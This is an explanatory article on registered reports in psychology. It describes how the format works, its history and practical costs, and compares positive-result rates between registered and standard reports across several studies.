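# Registered reports and the drop in positive findings in psychology

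## How a registered report works and what it was designed to prevent

A registered report is a journal article that reviewers assess and editors accept before the study is done. Reviewers see a standard report only after the results are in. For a registered report, the authors submit a question, a method and a plan of analysis. If these pass review, the editors promise to publish the paper whatever the study finds, as long as the authors follow the plan. The format took its present shape at a few psychology and neuroscience journals in 2012 and 2013. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a guide for neuropsychologists, cites a comparison in which 96% of standard psychology reports supported their first hypothesis and 44% of registered reports did.

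### The trouble with judging a paper by its results

Suppose a psychologist suspects that a short walk after learning helps people remember. She has two groups of volunteers learn forty word pairs. One group then walks for ten minutes while the other sits, and the next day she counts how many pairs each person recalls. She hypothesizes that the walkers will recall more.

If the difference is statistically significant, she will probably report a positive result, meaning a result that authors present as support for their hypothesis. Statistical significance means that a gap this large between the groups would be unlikely, usually less than a 5% chance, if walking did nothing. That 5% is the false-positive rate, or α, the chance that a test finds an effect when there is none. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists, and it depends heavily on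 the number of participants. If recall typically varies by about five pairs from person to person (a standard deviation of five), her power to detect a benefit of two pairs, the smallest she would care about, is a little under 25% with 20 people in each group and about 90% with 130.

Low power makes a study likely to miss a real effect. According to the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, the main online guide to the format, it also makes a positive result less believable. Suppose a field tests 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. With a significance threshold (α) of 5%, the 80 false hypotheses yield about 4 false positives. If power is 90%, the 20 true hypotheses yield 18 real positives, so 4 of the field's 22 positive results are wrong. If power is 25%, they yield only 5, so 4 of 9 positive results are wrong.

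That is the situation even when everybody behaves perfectly and every study gets published. In practice, editors have tended to prefer positive results, and researchers who need publications know it, which leads to three distortions.

- Publication bias means that positive results are more likely to reach print than negative ones. If twenty laboratories test the walking hypothesis and walking does nothing, on average one of them will get a significant result by luck; that one publishes, and the other nineteen put their data in a drawer.
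- P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach significance. The psychologist finds no difference in the number of pairs recalled, so she looks at speed of recall, then at errors, then at the women only, then at the under-thirties, and writes up whichever one "worked".
- HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. She notices that the walkers did better on emotional words, and writes an introduction that predicts exactly this.

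P-hacking can raise the chance of a false positive well above the nominal 5%. Five independent analyses of an effect that does not exist have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Real analyses of one data set overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat, but researchers can run more than five. This can happen without fraud, because a researcher can make each choice in good faith and still report a false positive.

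Knowing the results can also bias reviewers. A reviewer who dislikes a finding can always come up with a flaw in the method that they would have overlooked had they liked the finding. Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, suggested calling this CARKing, for "critiquing after the results are known."

In a registered report, editors decide whether to publish a study before there are any results. They therefore cannot favour positive results, and authors have much less to gain by manufacturing them.

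### One study, from proposal to publication

In this format, the psychologist first writes a Stage 1 manuscript, which contains the introduction, methods, planned analyses and any pilot results. It is roughly the first half of an ordinary paper, but far more detailed.

She will first notice the difference in her sample size. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* guidelines, which govern submissions to one psychology journal, specify power of at least 80%, which means about 100 people in each group for her study. The Center for Open Science specifies 90%, or about 130 people per group. Binney and colleagues note that Cortex, one of the journals that launched the format, specifies 90% power with α at 2% instead of 5%, so she would need about 165 per group. She should also not uncritically adopt an expected effect size from earlier papers, because publication bias has probably inflated it. She therefore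 plans around a benefit of two word pairs, the smallest she would find interesting.

She must also decide in advance who counts as a valid participant, which statistical test she will run, and what she will do if the data look odd. If a choice depends on the data, she can register a rule for making it, such as "if the scores are badly skewed, use this test instead". She must also include quality checks that don't depend on whether walking helps. For example, if everybody remembers nearly all the pairs, the memory test was too easy to show any difference between the groups.

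Finally, she states what each possible outcome would mean. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that runs this kind of review independently of any journal, requires every full proposal for a quantitative study that tests hypotheses to include a design table. The table links each question to its hypothesis, sample, analysis and interpretation, and to the theory that the outcome could show to be wrong. The interpretation section of her table might look like this.

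| Outcome | Conclusion fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Average recall in either group is below 4 or above 36 of the 40 pairs | None: the memory test was too hard or too easy |
| Walkers recall significantly more pairs | Supports the hypothesis |
| No significant difference, and a second test rules out a benefit of two pairs or more | Counts against the hypothesis: any benefit is too small to matter |
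| No significant difference, and the second test cannot rule out such a benefit | Inconclusive |
| Walkers recall significantly fewer pairs | Contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory that light exercise strengthens new memories |

The second test, called an equivalence test, is needed because a non-significant result does not by itself show that an effect is absent. The study may have been too small to find it. A larger sample makes an inconclusive result less likely. With 130 people in each group, the result is inconclusive only if the walkers' observed advantage falls between about 1.0 and 1.2 pairs, whereas with 20 in each group it is inconclusive most of the time, for anything from 0.7 pairs in the sitters' favour to 3.2 pairs in the walkers' favour.

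The manuscript then goes to reviewers. Under the PCI Registered Reports rules, they consider whether the question is valid, whether the hypothesis is plausible and follows from the reasoning, whether the methods are sound and feasible, whether the plan is detailed enough to leave no hidden room for choice, and whether the quality checks would reveal a failed experiment. They can recommend rejection on any of these grounds or ask for changes. Nobody has collected any data yet, so the psychologist can still fix the design, which is too late in a standard report. For example, a reviewer might point out that the sitting group will spend ten minutes on their phones, which could itself interfere with memory, and that the psychologist would then mistake the harm of phones for a benefit of walking.

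Editors differ on whether they may reject a sound proposal because it is unimportant. The Center for Open Science lets journals select the proposals that look most informative and important, while PCI Registered Reports forbids judging proposals on importance or novelty. The stricter rule has some merit. When Nosek and Lakens edited a set of proposals to repeat well-known experiments, some reviewers called a replication unimportant because they, as insiders, already knew that the original finding was shaky, even though nobody had published this.

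If the editor is satisfied after a revision or two, the psychologist receives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the study whatever the result, as long as she follows the plan. Someone then registers the protocol by depositing a dated copy that nobody can change unnoticed. PCI Registered Reports does this for its authors on the Open Science Framework, a research repository, either publicly or under an embargo of up to four years.

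The researcher recruits her volunteers only after the journal has accepted her plan. She could try to cheat by running the experiment first and submitting the "plan" afterwards. The Center for Open Science describes three safeguards against this: a log of the dates of data collection, a signed statement that she collected no data other than pilot data before the acceptance, and time-stamped raw data files. A determined fraudster could fake all of these. But reviewers nearly always ask for changes to the method, and she could not change an experiment she had already finished.

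Honest mishaps are more common. If a researcher's equipment breaks and has to be replaced, she must consult the editor before she finishes collecting data. PCI Registered Reports lets its editors approve minor changes, which the author then discloses in the paper. A study with a substantial change goes back to Stage 1. When two teams' samples fell far short of the registered number, Nosek and Lakens made both teams collect more data before accepting their papers.

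Once the psychologist has her results, she submits the Stage 2 manuscript. It has the same introduction and methods as the Stage 1 version, now in the past tense, plus results and a discussion. Reviewers may object that she departed from the protocol, that a crucial quality check failed, or that her conclusions go beyond the evidence, and an editor may reject the paper if she cannot fix such problems. They may not reject it because walking made no difference, or reopen the hypothesis or method they approved at Stage 1, even if they have since thought of a better design. Cambridge University Press' *How to peer review Registered Reports* tells reviewers that the decision will not depend on how important, novel or conclusive the results seem. Binney and colleagues describe rejection at Stage 2 as practically unheard of.

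The promise to publish binds the editors but not the author, so a psychologist can still withdraw the paper, either to take a spectacular result to a more famous journal or to leave a dull one unpublished. Many journals publish a notice of withdrawal with the original abstract. PCI Registered Reports records the reason for the withdrawal and makes the protocol public. These measures show readers that a result is missing, although they don't add it to the literature.

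### Unplanned analyses, and the difference from preregistration

A registered report can still include unplanned discoveries. If the psychologist notices, while going through her data, that walking seemed to help only the older volunteers, she can report it, but she must put it under a separate heading, such as "Exploratory analyses", and cannot base her main conclusion on it. Nosek and Lakens explain that a p-value (the number behind a claim of significance) loses its meaning in an exploratory analysis, because nobody knows how many other patterns the researcher would have been equally happy to find. The observation about older volunteers may be the most interesting thing in the paper, but it is still only a suggestion that needs to be tested in another study.

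Registered reports are also easy to confuse with preregistration, which means depositing a dated study plan before the study, usually without review and with no promise of publication. Binney and colleagues describe the two most prominent preregistration sites. AsPredicted's form has 11 questions, and the standard form on the Open Science Framework has 14 mandatory ones. No expert checks the quality of the answers, and a plan on AsPredicted can stay private forever. An editor can still reject the finished paper for being uninteresting.

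Preregistration works mainly by letting readers compare the paper with the plan, if they choose to. It gives the author a reason to resist p-hacking and HARKing, but does very little about publication bias. Some journals go further by reviewing a study protocol and publishing it as a separate article. The author gets expert criticism early, but usually no promise that the results will be published.

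Registered reports also vary in strictness. In the standard version, no data exist when the editor accepts the plan. PCI Registered Reports also accepts plans for analysing existing data, and grades plans from 6 (no data yet) down to 1 (the authors have seen the key variables but have not run the planned analyses). Plans with lower grades require extra safeguards, such as a stricter threshold for significance or an analyst who doesn't know which group is which. Authors who already know the results of the planned analyses are not eligible.

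### Where the format came from

The idea is much older than the format. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed that reviewers judge a study by its procedures alone, so that they could not approve the procedures and then reject the study over its results. In 1975 Martin Johnson went further in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, proposing that experimenters write the paper up to the point where the data go in, and begin the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish the outcome. Parapsychologists, who study topics such as telepathy, had more reason than most researchers to expect others to disbelieve their positive results. The journal ran articles on this model, alongside ordinary ones, from 1976 to 1992, but mainstream scientists took no notice.

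Medicine was meanwhile adopting one half of the system, the registration of study plans. A 1997 US law required researchers to register certain clinical trials, the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 a committee of leading medical editors had made registration a condition of publication in their journals. But editors still decided whether to publish a trial after seeing its results.

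The combination of early review and a binding promise came to psychology in 2012, when editors at *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* independently proposed it. Both journals opened to submissions in this format in 2013, as did *Social Psychology* for a special issue. Nosek and Lakens edited the special issue, which appeared in 2014, and believed it was the first issue of any journal in any discipline to consist entirely of preregistered replications. They received 36 preliminary proposals, invited 24 full ones and accepted 14, then commissioned a fifteenth article as a second attempt at one of the same experiments. For each original study with a living author, they invited at least one author to review the replication plan. This seems a sensible way to deal with CARKing, because the person most likely to complain about the method afterwards could complain beforehand.

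The format has since spread quickly by the standards of academic publishing. Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018), in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, counted 91 journals that had adopted it by February 2018, and also 91 finished articles. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* reports that 278 journals had a regular registered-report option in July 2023, still a tiny fraction of all academic journals. The Center for Open Science listed over 300 in mid-2026, including journals that have used the format only for a single special issue. *Nature* began to take registered reports in 2023 and announced in May 2026 that it would take them in every field it covers.

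Counting the articles is harder, and no reliable current total seems to exist. By 2021, 94 journals had published 591 finished registered reports, but more than 300 offered the format, so most of those journals had not yet published one. Organisers of a session at the SIPS (2025) conference, a meeting of psychologists concerned with research reform, wanted to build a maintained database of published registered reports because there wasn't one, and Krenzer, of Duke University, was still working on it with colleagues in 2026. Any total will also depend on the definition. The *Registered Report* collection from JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, held 672 articles in 2025, more than the 2021 count, but JMIR asks only that the protocol "ideally" appear before data collection.

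Uneven standards like these are part of why PCI Registered Reports was founded. Chambers (2021), who brought the format to *Cortex* and helped found the platform, complained of inconsistent editorial standards across journals, inconsistent access to accepted protocols, and publishers' power to decide which studies enter the record. The platform reviews both stages itself, publishes the reviews of accepted work, and charges authors nothing. Journals it lists as "friendly" have agreed to take any paper it recommends without further scientific review, provided the paper fits their scope and meets their preset requirements.

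### The wait before work can begin

The main practical drawback is that researchers must wait for reviewers before they can collect data, which leaves the laboratory idle. Researchers who submit a standard report also wait months for reviewers, but they have already finished the study and can start the next one. The Center for Open Science puts the average time to a final Stage 1 decision at about nine weeks, excluding the time authors spend on revisions. At PCI Registered Reports, the first round alone takes four to eight weeks. The total delay is commonly several months, which is tolerable for a professor with several projects under way but a serious problem for a student with a one-year grant.

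Registered reports are harder to carry out when an ethics committee has to approve the exact protocol. If the journal's reviewers want changes after the committee has approved it, the researchers must go back to the committee, which may refuse. Committees can also object to the large samples required for registered reports, if a study doesn't strictly need that many patients. Binney and colleagues examined how this affects research on people with brain damage or disease. Nearly half of the 145 standard reports that *Cortex* accepted in 2022 involved such patients, compared with one of the 62 registered reports it accepted between 2018 and 2022.

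Authors can shorten the wait. PCI Registered Reports offers scheduled review, in which authors first send a one-page summary and book a review week at least six weeks ahead. The editor finds reviewers for that week while the authors write the full manuscript. Authors can also start collecting data during the review and accept a lower grade for protection against bias. They then lose much of the benefit of expert advice on the design, because advice that comes after half the volunteers have taken part is not much more useful than advice that comes at the end.

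## How often registered and standard reports confirm their hypotheses

The figures of 44% and 96% come from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021). Four other teams have counted positive results in registered reports, in psychology and neighbouring fields, and all four also found a smaller share than in standard reports. The gap ranges from 16 to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the field, which standard reports are used for comparison, and whether the researchers count only a paper's first hypothesis or all of them.

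### Where the 44% and the 96% come from

Scheel and her colleagues tried to include every registered report published in psychology by November 2018, and ended up with 71. *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019), a conference abstract about an earlier stage of the project, describes the sorting. Scheel started with a list kept by the Center for Open Science, which then had 152 entries. Of these, 81 were psychology papers that were definitely registered reports. She excluded 13 of the 81 because they tested no hypothesis or could not be coded for some other reason, which left 68 at that stage.

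*An excess of positive results* selected standard reports using a method that Daniele Fanelli had used in 2010. According to the preprint, the team searched 633 journals for the phrase "test* the hypothes*", where each asterisk stands for any ending, as in "tested the hypothesis" or "testing the hypotheses". They then drew a random sample of the matching papers published between 2013 and 2018. The final sample had 152 papers.

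The coder found the first hypothesis mentioned in each paper and checked whether the paper reported support for it. In the 2019 version, partial support counted as a positive result. By this method, 44% of registered reports (31 of 71) were positive, compared with 96% of standard reports (146 of 152).

Scheel had preregistered the comparison. She predicted that registered reports would have fewer positive results, and said she would reject this prediction if the difference was significantly smaller than six percentage points. The difference in the 2019 count was 53 percentage points.

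Many early registered reports were replications, meaning attempts to repeat somebody else's experiment, which might explain their lower rate of positive results. Psychologists often repeat a famous study because they doubt it, so replications would be expected to fail more often. In the 2019 count, 42 of the 68 registered reports contained a replication and none of the standard reports did. The replications were positive 36% of the time and the original studies 54%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the later version, the registered reports were still only 50% positive after the team left out direct replications, which copy the earlier method as closely as possible. Replications therefore account for about six points of a 52-point gap. The 54% figure for original studies is rough because the 2019 count included only 26 such papers, and the underlying rate could plausibly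 be anything from about 35% to 71%.

The two samples mostly came from different journals. Only three journals supplied both kinds of article, as O'Mahony (2023) points out in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University. Later authors sometimes wrongly describe the standard reports as matched to the registered ones. O'Mahony does so herself in her first chapter, but gives the correct description two pages later.

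The 96% is in line with earlier surveys. Theodore Sterling pointed out psychology's very high rate of positive results in 1959. Fanelli's 2010 survey, which used the same search phrase, found 91.5% for psychology, and his 2012 survey found 95%. The slight rise from 91.5% to 96% may be due to chance, since the margin of error for a random sample of 152 papers runs from about 92% to 98%. But the rate had clearly not fallen, even though psychologists had spent most of the intervening decade arguing about publication bias.

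In another survey of the standard literature, Vasilev (2013) looked at articles in European psychology journals. At least one hypothesis was supported in 95.4% of the articles, and every hypothesis was supported in 73%, so more than a fifth of the articles had mixed results. Whether a mixed article counts as a success depends on the counting rule. If only the first hypothesis is counted, the article is recorded as either a success or a failure, and the mixed result is lost.

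### Counting every hypothesis

Allen and Mehler (2019) counted all the hypotheses in registered reports as a side analysis in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, an advice article for early-career researchers. They too used the Center for Open Science's list, in its September 2018 version, but included biomedical papers as well as psychological ones. They surveyed 127 registered reports and analysed 113, which contained 296 hypotheses. The data did not support 60.5% of these, so the positive rate was just under 40%. Replications again did somewhat worse than original studies, with 66% of their 153 hypotheses unsupported, compared with 54.5% of the 143 in original studies.

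This is good evidence about registered reports but weak evidence about the gap between them and standard reports, because Allen and Mehler collected no standard reports. They compared their 60.5% with published estimates that between 5% and 20% of results in the ordinary literature are null. Allen and Mehler's *Correction*, published seven months later because the original article had cited the wrong papers, attributes this range to Fanelli's 2012 survey and a 2018 survey by Cristea and Ioannidis of p-values in the tables and figures of leading science journals. A p-value in a table is not the same as a hypothesis, and neither survey counted every hypothesis in a paper. Allen and Mehler also tested their result against a null rate of 30%, well above either estimate, and the difference was still far too large to attribute to chance. They called the comparison exploratory, which seems right.

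O'Mahony made the most careful comparison to date. She collected 170 registered reports in psychology and closely related areas (neuroscience, health and education), published up to October 2020. She paired each with two standard reports, because one might match well on topic and the other on design. She looked for these in the same issue of the same journal, or in the issue before or after, and chose the closest on topic, then on design, and if possible on the kind and number of participants. Some pairings were loose because each issue contains a limited number of articles. On her own four-point scale, she rated 36% of the standard reports as very relevant to their registered reports, 56% as somewhat relevant and 7% as somewhat irrelevant.

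She then coded every hypothesis in every paper, at up to three levels. One of her examples is a standard report with three experiments on jokes at the expense of a group. Its authors predicted that people take such jokes better from a member of the group, which is one hypothesis for the whole article. Each experiment had its own version, adding three more, and each version included four specific predictions: people would find the joke more acceptable, less offensive and funnier, and would think better of the person telling it. O'Mahony therefore coded 16 hypotheses in a paper where Scheel and her colleagues would code one.

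For each paper, she calculated the share of hypotheses that the data supported, then averaged these shares across papers. She excluded articles in which she could find no hypothesis, which left 140 registered and 241 standard reports, with a little over four hypotheses each. The average share with full or partial support was 0.46 in registered reports and 0.78 in standard reports. For full support alone, the averages were 0.35 and 0.62.

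O'Mahony considers her results very similar to those of Scheel and her colleagues, based on the medians. The median registered report found support for half its hypotheses, and the median standard report for all of them. But the medians make the two studies seem closer than they are, because a median of 100% shows only that at least half of the standard reports confirmed every hypothesis, not how the rest did. The means, which take in all the papers, are 32 points apart, while Scheel's figures are 52 points apart. Both studies found a large difference in the same direction.

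### Sport science and parapsychology

Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to sport and exercise science in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, itself a registered report. They searched two large databases in late 2024 and screened 4,693 records, but found only ten registered reports with at least one hypothesis. They matched these by journal and year of publication to 59 standard reports. The result for the first hypothesis was positive in 70% of the registered reports and 86% of the standard ones. Across all hypotheses, results were positive for 54% of the 41 in registered reports and 79% of the 162 in standard reports.

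Ten registered reports are too few to support much of a conclusion. If one more first hypothesis had been confirmed, the registered rate would have been 80%, compared with 86% for standard reports. Tsai and colleagues call the first-hypothesis difference "marginally significant", but its p-value of .095 misses the usual threshold of .05. That value also seems to come from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that registered reports confirm fewer hypotheses. An ordinary two-sided comparison of 7 out of 10 with 51 out of 59 gives a p-value of about .19. The difference across all hypotheses is clearly significant (p < .001), but the 41 registered hypotheses come from the same ten papers. Hypotheses in one paper share participants and often a theory, so they tend to succeed or fail together and provide less information than 41 separate studies would.

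The parapsychology comparison uses older studies and is in some ways better. For *Registered reports: an early example and analysis*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) collected all the experiments on psychic ability that the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, launched by Martin Johnson and Sybo Schouten, had published in the years when it ran both kinds of article. A research assistant removed the front page of each paper, where a footnote revealed whether it was a registered report, and shuffled the papers. Two of the three researchers then coded them without knowing which were which. They excluded 4 experiments with no formal hypothesis and 15 that the original experimenters had declared fatally flawed, which left 25 registered reports with 131 hypotheses and 35 standard reports with 232.

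In the registered reports, 11 of the 131 tests (8.4%) were significant, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the standard reports. The difference remained in a statistical model that allowed for the clustering of tests within experiments. It also remained when Wiseman and his colleagues accounted for publication date and for whether the experiment concerned extra-sensory perception (knowing things without using the senses) or psychokinesis (moving or influencing things by thought).

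This comparison is unusually informative because most scientists think they know the right answer, which is that nobody has psychic powers. If so, every hypothesis in the journal is false, and about 5% of tests should come out significant by luck. That would be six or seven of the 131 registered tests. The actual number was eleven, which is a few more than expected, but luck alone would produce eleven or more about 6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the registered rate, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes 5%, while the interval for the standard reports is 21.5% to 36.4%. So the registered reports look roughly as they should if there is nothing to find, but the standard reports have too many significant results. Ordinary psychology has no such benchmark, because nobody knows what share of psychologists' hypotheses are true. We therefore can't tell whether 44% is too low, too high or about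 right.

The parapsychology study has its own weaknesses. Authors chose whether to submit a plan in advance, and the more careful experimenters may have been more likely to do so. The journal's editors asked for less detail than a modern journal does. As far as Wiseman and his colleagues know, the editors kept none of the plans, so nobody can check whether the authors followed them.

### The five comparisons side by side

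| Comparison | Papers, registered / standard | What counts | Registered | Standard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | 71 / 152 | First hypothesis in each paper | 44% | 96% | 52 |
| The same, without direct replications | part of the 71 / 152 | First hypothesis in each paper | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| Allen and Mehler, psychology and biomedicine | 113 / none of their own | All 296 hypotheses, pooled | 40% | 80–95% (earlier surveys) | about 40–55 |
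| O'Mahony, psychology and related areas | 140 / 241 | Average share per paper, full or partial support | 46% | 78% | 32 |
| The same, stricter count | 140 / 241 | Average share per paper, full support only | 35% | 62% | 27 |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | 10 / 59 | First hypothesis in each paper | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| The same, all hypotheses | 10 / 59 | All 203 hypotheses, pooled | 54% | 79% | 25 |
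| Wiseman and colleagues, parapsychology | 25 / 35 | All 363 tests, pooled | 8.4% | 28.4% | 20 |

Some of these percentages measure different things. Suppose the psychologist with the walking experiment publishes two papers. In one she tests a single hypothesis, that walkers recall more word pairs, and confirms it. In the other she tests nine hypotheses and confirms three, including the first. If we count only the first hypothesis in each paper, her positive rate is 100%. If we pool all ten hypotheses, which gives more weight to the paper that tests more of them, it is 40%. If we give the papers equal weight by averaging their separate rates, as O'Mahony did, it is 67%.

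Counting only the first hypothesis makes coding simpler, because each paper needs one judgement and the coder doesn't have to decide how many hypotheses it contains. It also follows Fanelli's method, so the 96% can be compared with his 91.5%. But the first hypothesis may not be typical of the rest.

### Why O'Mahony found a smaller gap

The gap between standard and registered reports is 52 percentage points in Scheel's comparison and 32 in O'Mahony's. Nearly all of the difference comes from standard reports, whose confirmation rate is 96% in Scheel's study and 78% in O'Mahony's. The rate for registered reports is about the same in both, at 44% and 46%. An explanation for the smaller gap therefore has to account mainly for the lower rate among O'Mahony's standard reports.

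Counting more hypotheses lowers the confirmation rate only if later hypotheses fail more often than first ones. There is good reason to expect this in standard reports, because authors write them after seeing the results and can put the prediction that worked first. In a registered report, authors fix the order at Stage 1. O'Mahony reports that Scheel and her colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and thought it might have slightly inflated the rate of positive results among their standard reports.

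Scheel's team and Allen and Mehler both studied the registered reports that existed in autumn 2018, so their samples must overlap heavily. Scheel's team counted only the first hypothesis in each report and found that 44% were supported, while Allen and Mehler counted every hypothesis and found that 40% were. The choice of which hypotheses to count therefore seems to matter little for registered reports. Vasilev's survey suggests that it does matter for standard reports, because many of the articles he surveyed had both supported and unsupported hypotheses.

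But the only researchers to apply both rules to the same matched papers, in sport science, found that counting all hypotheses instead of only the first lowered the standard rate by 7 points and the registered rate by 16, so the gap grew from 16 points to 25. If standard reports were listing their confirmed hypotheses first, the standard rate should have fallen further than the registered one. The sample had only ten registered reports, so this result may well be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the ordering explanation as settled.

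The choice of journals is the other main possible explanation. Scheel's standard reports came from all over psychology, while O'Mahony's came from journals that publish registered reports. Those journals may also be stricter with other papers, for instance by requiring authors to share their data, so their standard reports would contain more negative results than the average psychology paper. That alone would lower the share of positive results in O'Mahony's standard reports. In that case, Scheel's 52 points would be the gap between registered reports and psychology at large, and O'Mahony's 32 points would be closer to the gap between registered and standard reports in the same journal.

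The search phrase may also have contributed. Papers containing "we tested the hypothesis that" are usually built around one clear prediction, while O'Mahony's standard reports include many vaguer predictions. Scheel and her colleagues acknowledged that papers with this phrase might not represent all research that tests hypotheses. They found 64 different phrases introducing 97 hypotheses in registered reports, so a search for any single phrase will miss many papers.

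Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these differences contributes. An easy first step would be to count only the first hypothesis in each of O'Mahony's 381 papers. If the rate for standard reports rose from 78% to about 96%, the counting rule would be responsible, but if it didn't change, the cause would be the journals or the search phrase.

### What the coders had to judge

All these figures rest on somebody reading papers and making decisions, and the decisions are harder than the tidy percentages suggest.

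Coders must first decide which papers are registered reports. O'Mahony removed 40 articles from her collection at a late stage, after finding that the publisher JMIR gave its registered-report number to any paper with a protocol published in a journal, whether or not an editor had promised to publish the results.

Coders must then find the hypotheses. Some authors write "we predicted that", which is easy to spot. Others write that they "investigated the effect" of one thing on another, and the coder has to work out from the context what they expected. In O'Mahony's sample, about a third of the hypotheses in the average paper were of this second kind, in both registered and standard reports. Coders must also decide how many hypotheses a sentence contains. O'Mahony cites a study of preregistrations in which agreement between coders on the number of hypotheses was as low as 14%.

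Finally, coders must decide whether the data supported the hypothesis. Suppose the psychologist predicts that walkers will recall more words and make fewer errors, and only the first is true. A generous coder calls this a positive result and a strict one does not. In O'Mahony's data, leaving out partial support lowers the registered share by 11 points and the standard share by 16, but the standard share is still about 1.7 or 1.8 times the registered share under either rule. About 8% of the papers in her sample tested rival hypotheses, so that one had to fail if the other succeeded. This is a good way to test a theory, but it means the paper can never score 100%. Such papers were equally common in both groups, so they cannot explain the gap.

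Two coders working separately on the same paper often disagreed. O'Mahony recorded the discrepancies for 27 papers that she and an assistant had both coded, and they averaged about five per registered report and seven per standard report. These counts cover everything they coded, including sample sizes and data sharing, but one or two discrepancies per paper were major, and those tended to concern the hypotheses. Double coding took so long that she stopped, and for most papers she checked her own coding later.

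O'Mahony and her assistants knew which papers were registered reports, as did Scheel's team, whereas the coders in the parapsychology study did not. Both teams also expected registered reports to have fewer positive results. Some of those involved had a stake in the format: Lakens had edited the 2014 special issue of registered replications, and Chambers, who brought registered reports to *Cortex*, supervised O'Mahony's thesis. Some of this probably influenced at least one close call in the coding.

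Coder bias is much less likely to explain the whole gap than part of it. To create a 32-point difference where none existed, O'Mahony and her assistants would have had to misjudge about one hypothesis in six in each group, always against the registered reports and in favour of the standard ones. The coders who found the 52-point difference would have had to misjudge an even larger share, though they had only one hypothesis per paper to judge. In parapsychology, where the coders did not know which papers were which, the rate of positive results was still more than three times as high in standard reports as in registered reports.

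## The view that registered reports remove bias

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the 44% in registered reports reflects how often psychologists' hypotheses hold up. On this view, the 96% in standard reports is too high because negative results have gone unpublished or authors have turned them into positive ones.

The people who created the format had this problem in mind. In *A vaccine against bias*, Chambers recalls that a journal rejected his first paper in 1999 after a reviewer wrote that the methods were solid but the findings not very important. Nosek and Lakens complained that scientists had few incentives to report negative results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens are more cautious about their own numbers in *An Excess of Positive Results*, calling a reduction in publication bias, in false positives, or in both "a plausible factor" in the gap.

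### Why 96% is too high

The best argument for this view is arithmetic. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true. True hypotheses come out positive at a rate equal to the power and false ones at rate α, so if nobody hides or massages anything,

share of positive results = π × power + (1 − π) × α

Registered reports commonly aim for 90% power with α at 5%. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, then for 44% of results to be positive we need 0.44 = 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π), which gives π = 0.39 / 0.85, or about 0.46. So if registered reports are unbiased, a little under half of the hypotheses they test are true, which seems a respectable rate for psychologists testing things they don't already know.

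The same formula cannot give 96% positive results if studies have 90% power. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true (π = 1), these studies would detect only 90% of the effects. At 50% power, the maximum would be 50%.

A study planned around a small effect has more than 90% power if the real effect is large. With 99% power, a literature without bias could reach 96% positive results if about 97% of its hypotheses were true. But psychologists who were right that often about effects that large would have little need to run the experiments.

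Some researchers think π is much lower than 0.46. Replication Index's *Estimating Power, Publication Bias, and the False Discovery Risk of Psychological Science* (2025) discusses an estimate that only 9 in 100 psychological hypotheses are true. The estimate comes from a prediction market in which people bet on which findings would replicate. If it is right and power is 50%, fewer than 10% of honest results would be positive. We can't use the formula to determine which value of π is right, but none of the proposed values would produce a positive rate near 96%.

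### How much selection turns 44% into 96%

Suppose the psychologists who write standard reports initially get positive results as often as those who write registered ones. Of every 100 studies they run, 44 would come out positive and 56 negative.

If selective publication is the only bias, all 44 positive studies are published. For them to make up 96% of the literature, the total must be about 45.8 papers, only 1.8 of them negative. That is about one-thirtieth of the 56 negative studies, so a negative study would have to be published about one-thirtieth as often as a positive one.

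P-hacking reduces the amount of suppression required. If authors first turn half the negative studies into positive ones, there are 72 positive studies and 28 negative. Three of the negative studies can then be published alongside the 72 positive ones, so a negative study is published about one-ninth as often as a positive one. If journals and authors suppressed nothing, authors would have to turn 52 of the 56 negative studies into positive ones.

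These scenarios differ in how far we should trust the published positives. With π at 0.46, about 41 of the original 44 positive results are real effects and 3 are flukes. The 56 negative studies include about 5 real effects that the researchers missed and 51 false hypotheses. Converting negatives into positives therefore adds mostly false claims to the literature, whereas hiding them adds none.

| Share of negative studies that authors turn positive | How often a remaining negative study reaches print, relative to a positive one | Published positives that are real effects |
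|---|---|---|
| None | One-thirtieth as often | 94% |
| Half | One-ninth as often | 61% |
| Four-fifths | One-third as often | 51% |
| 93% | Equally often | 48% |

Converting so many studies by p-hacking alone would take many extra analyses. If each independent analysis has a 5% chance of giving a positive result, an author would need 13 or 14 more to have an even chance of rescuing a failed study. Rescuing four-fifths of failed studies would take about 31 for each study. HARKing is easier because the author can build the paper around whatever else turned up. Some of these replacement findings will be real, so the percentages in the last column may be too low where HARKing is common.

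### What happens to null results

To measure the file drawer directly, researchers need a list of studies compiled before the results were known. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found such a list in the archive of TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. Researchers compete for places with peer-reviewed proposals, and their designs must have adequate statistical power, so the studies were fairly good and the null results were not just a consequence of small samples.

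Franco and her colleagues looked for publications from the experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They were able to learn what happened to 221 studies and what the results were. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most of the hypotheses were unsupported, and mixed otherwise. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, 50% of those with mixed results, and 20% of those with null results.

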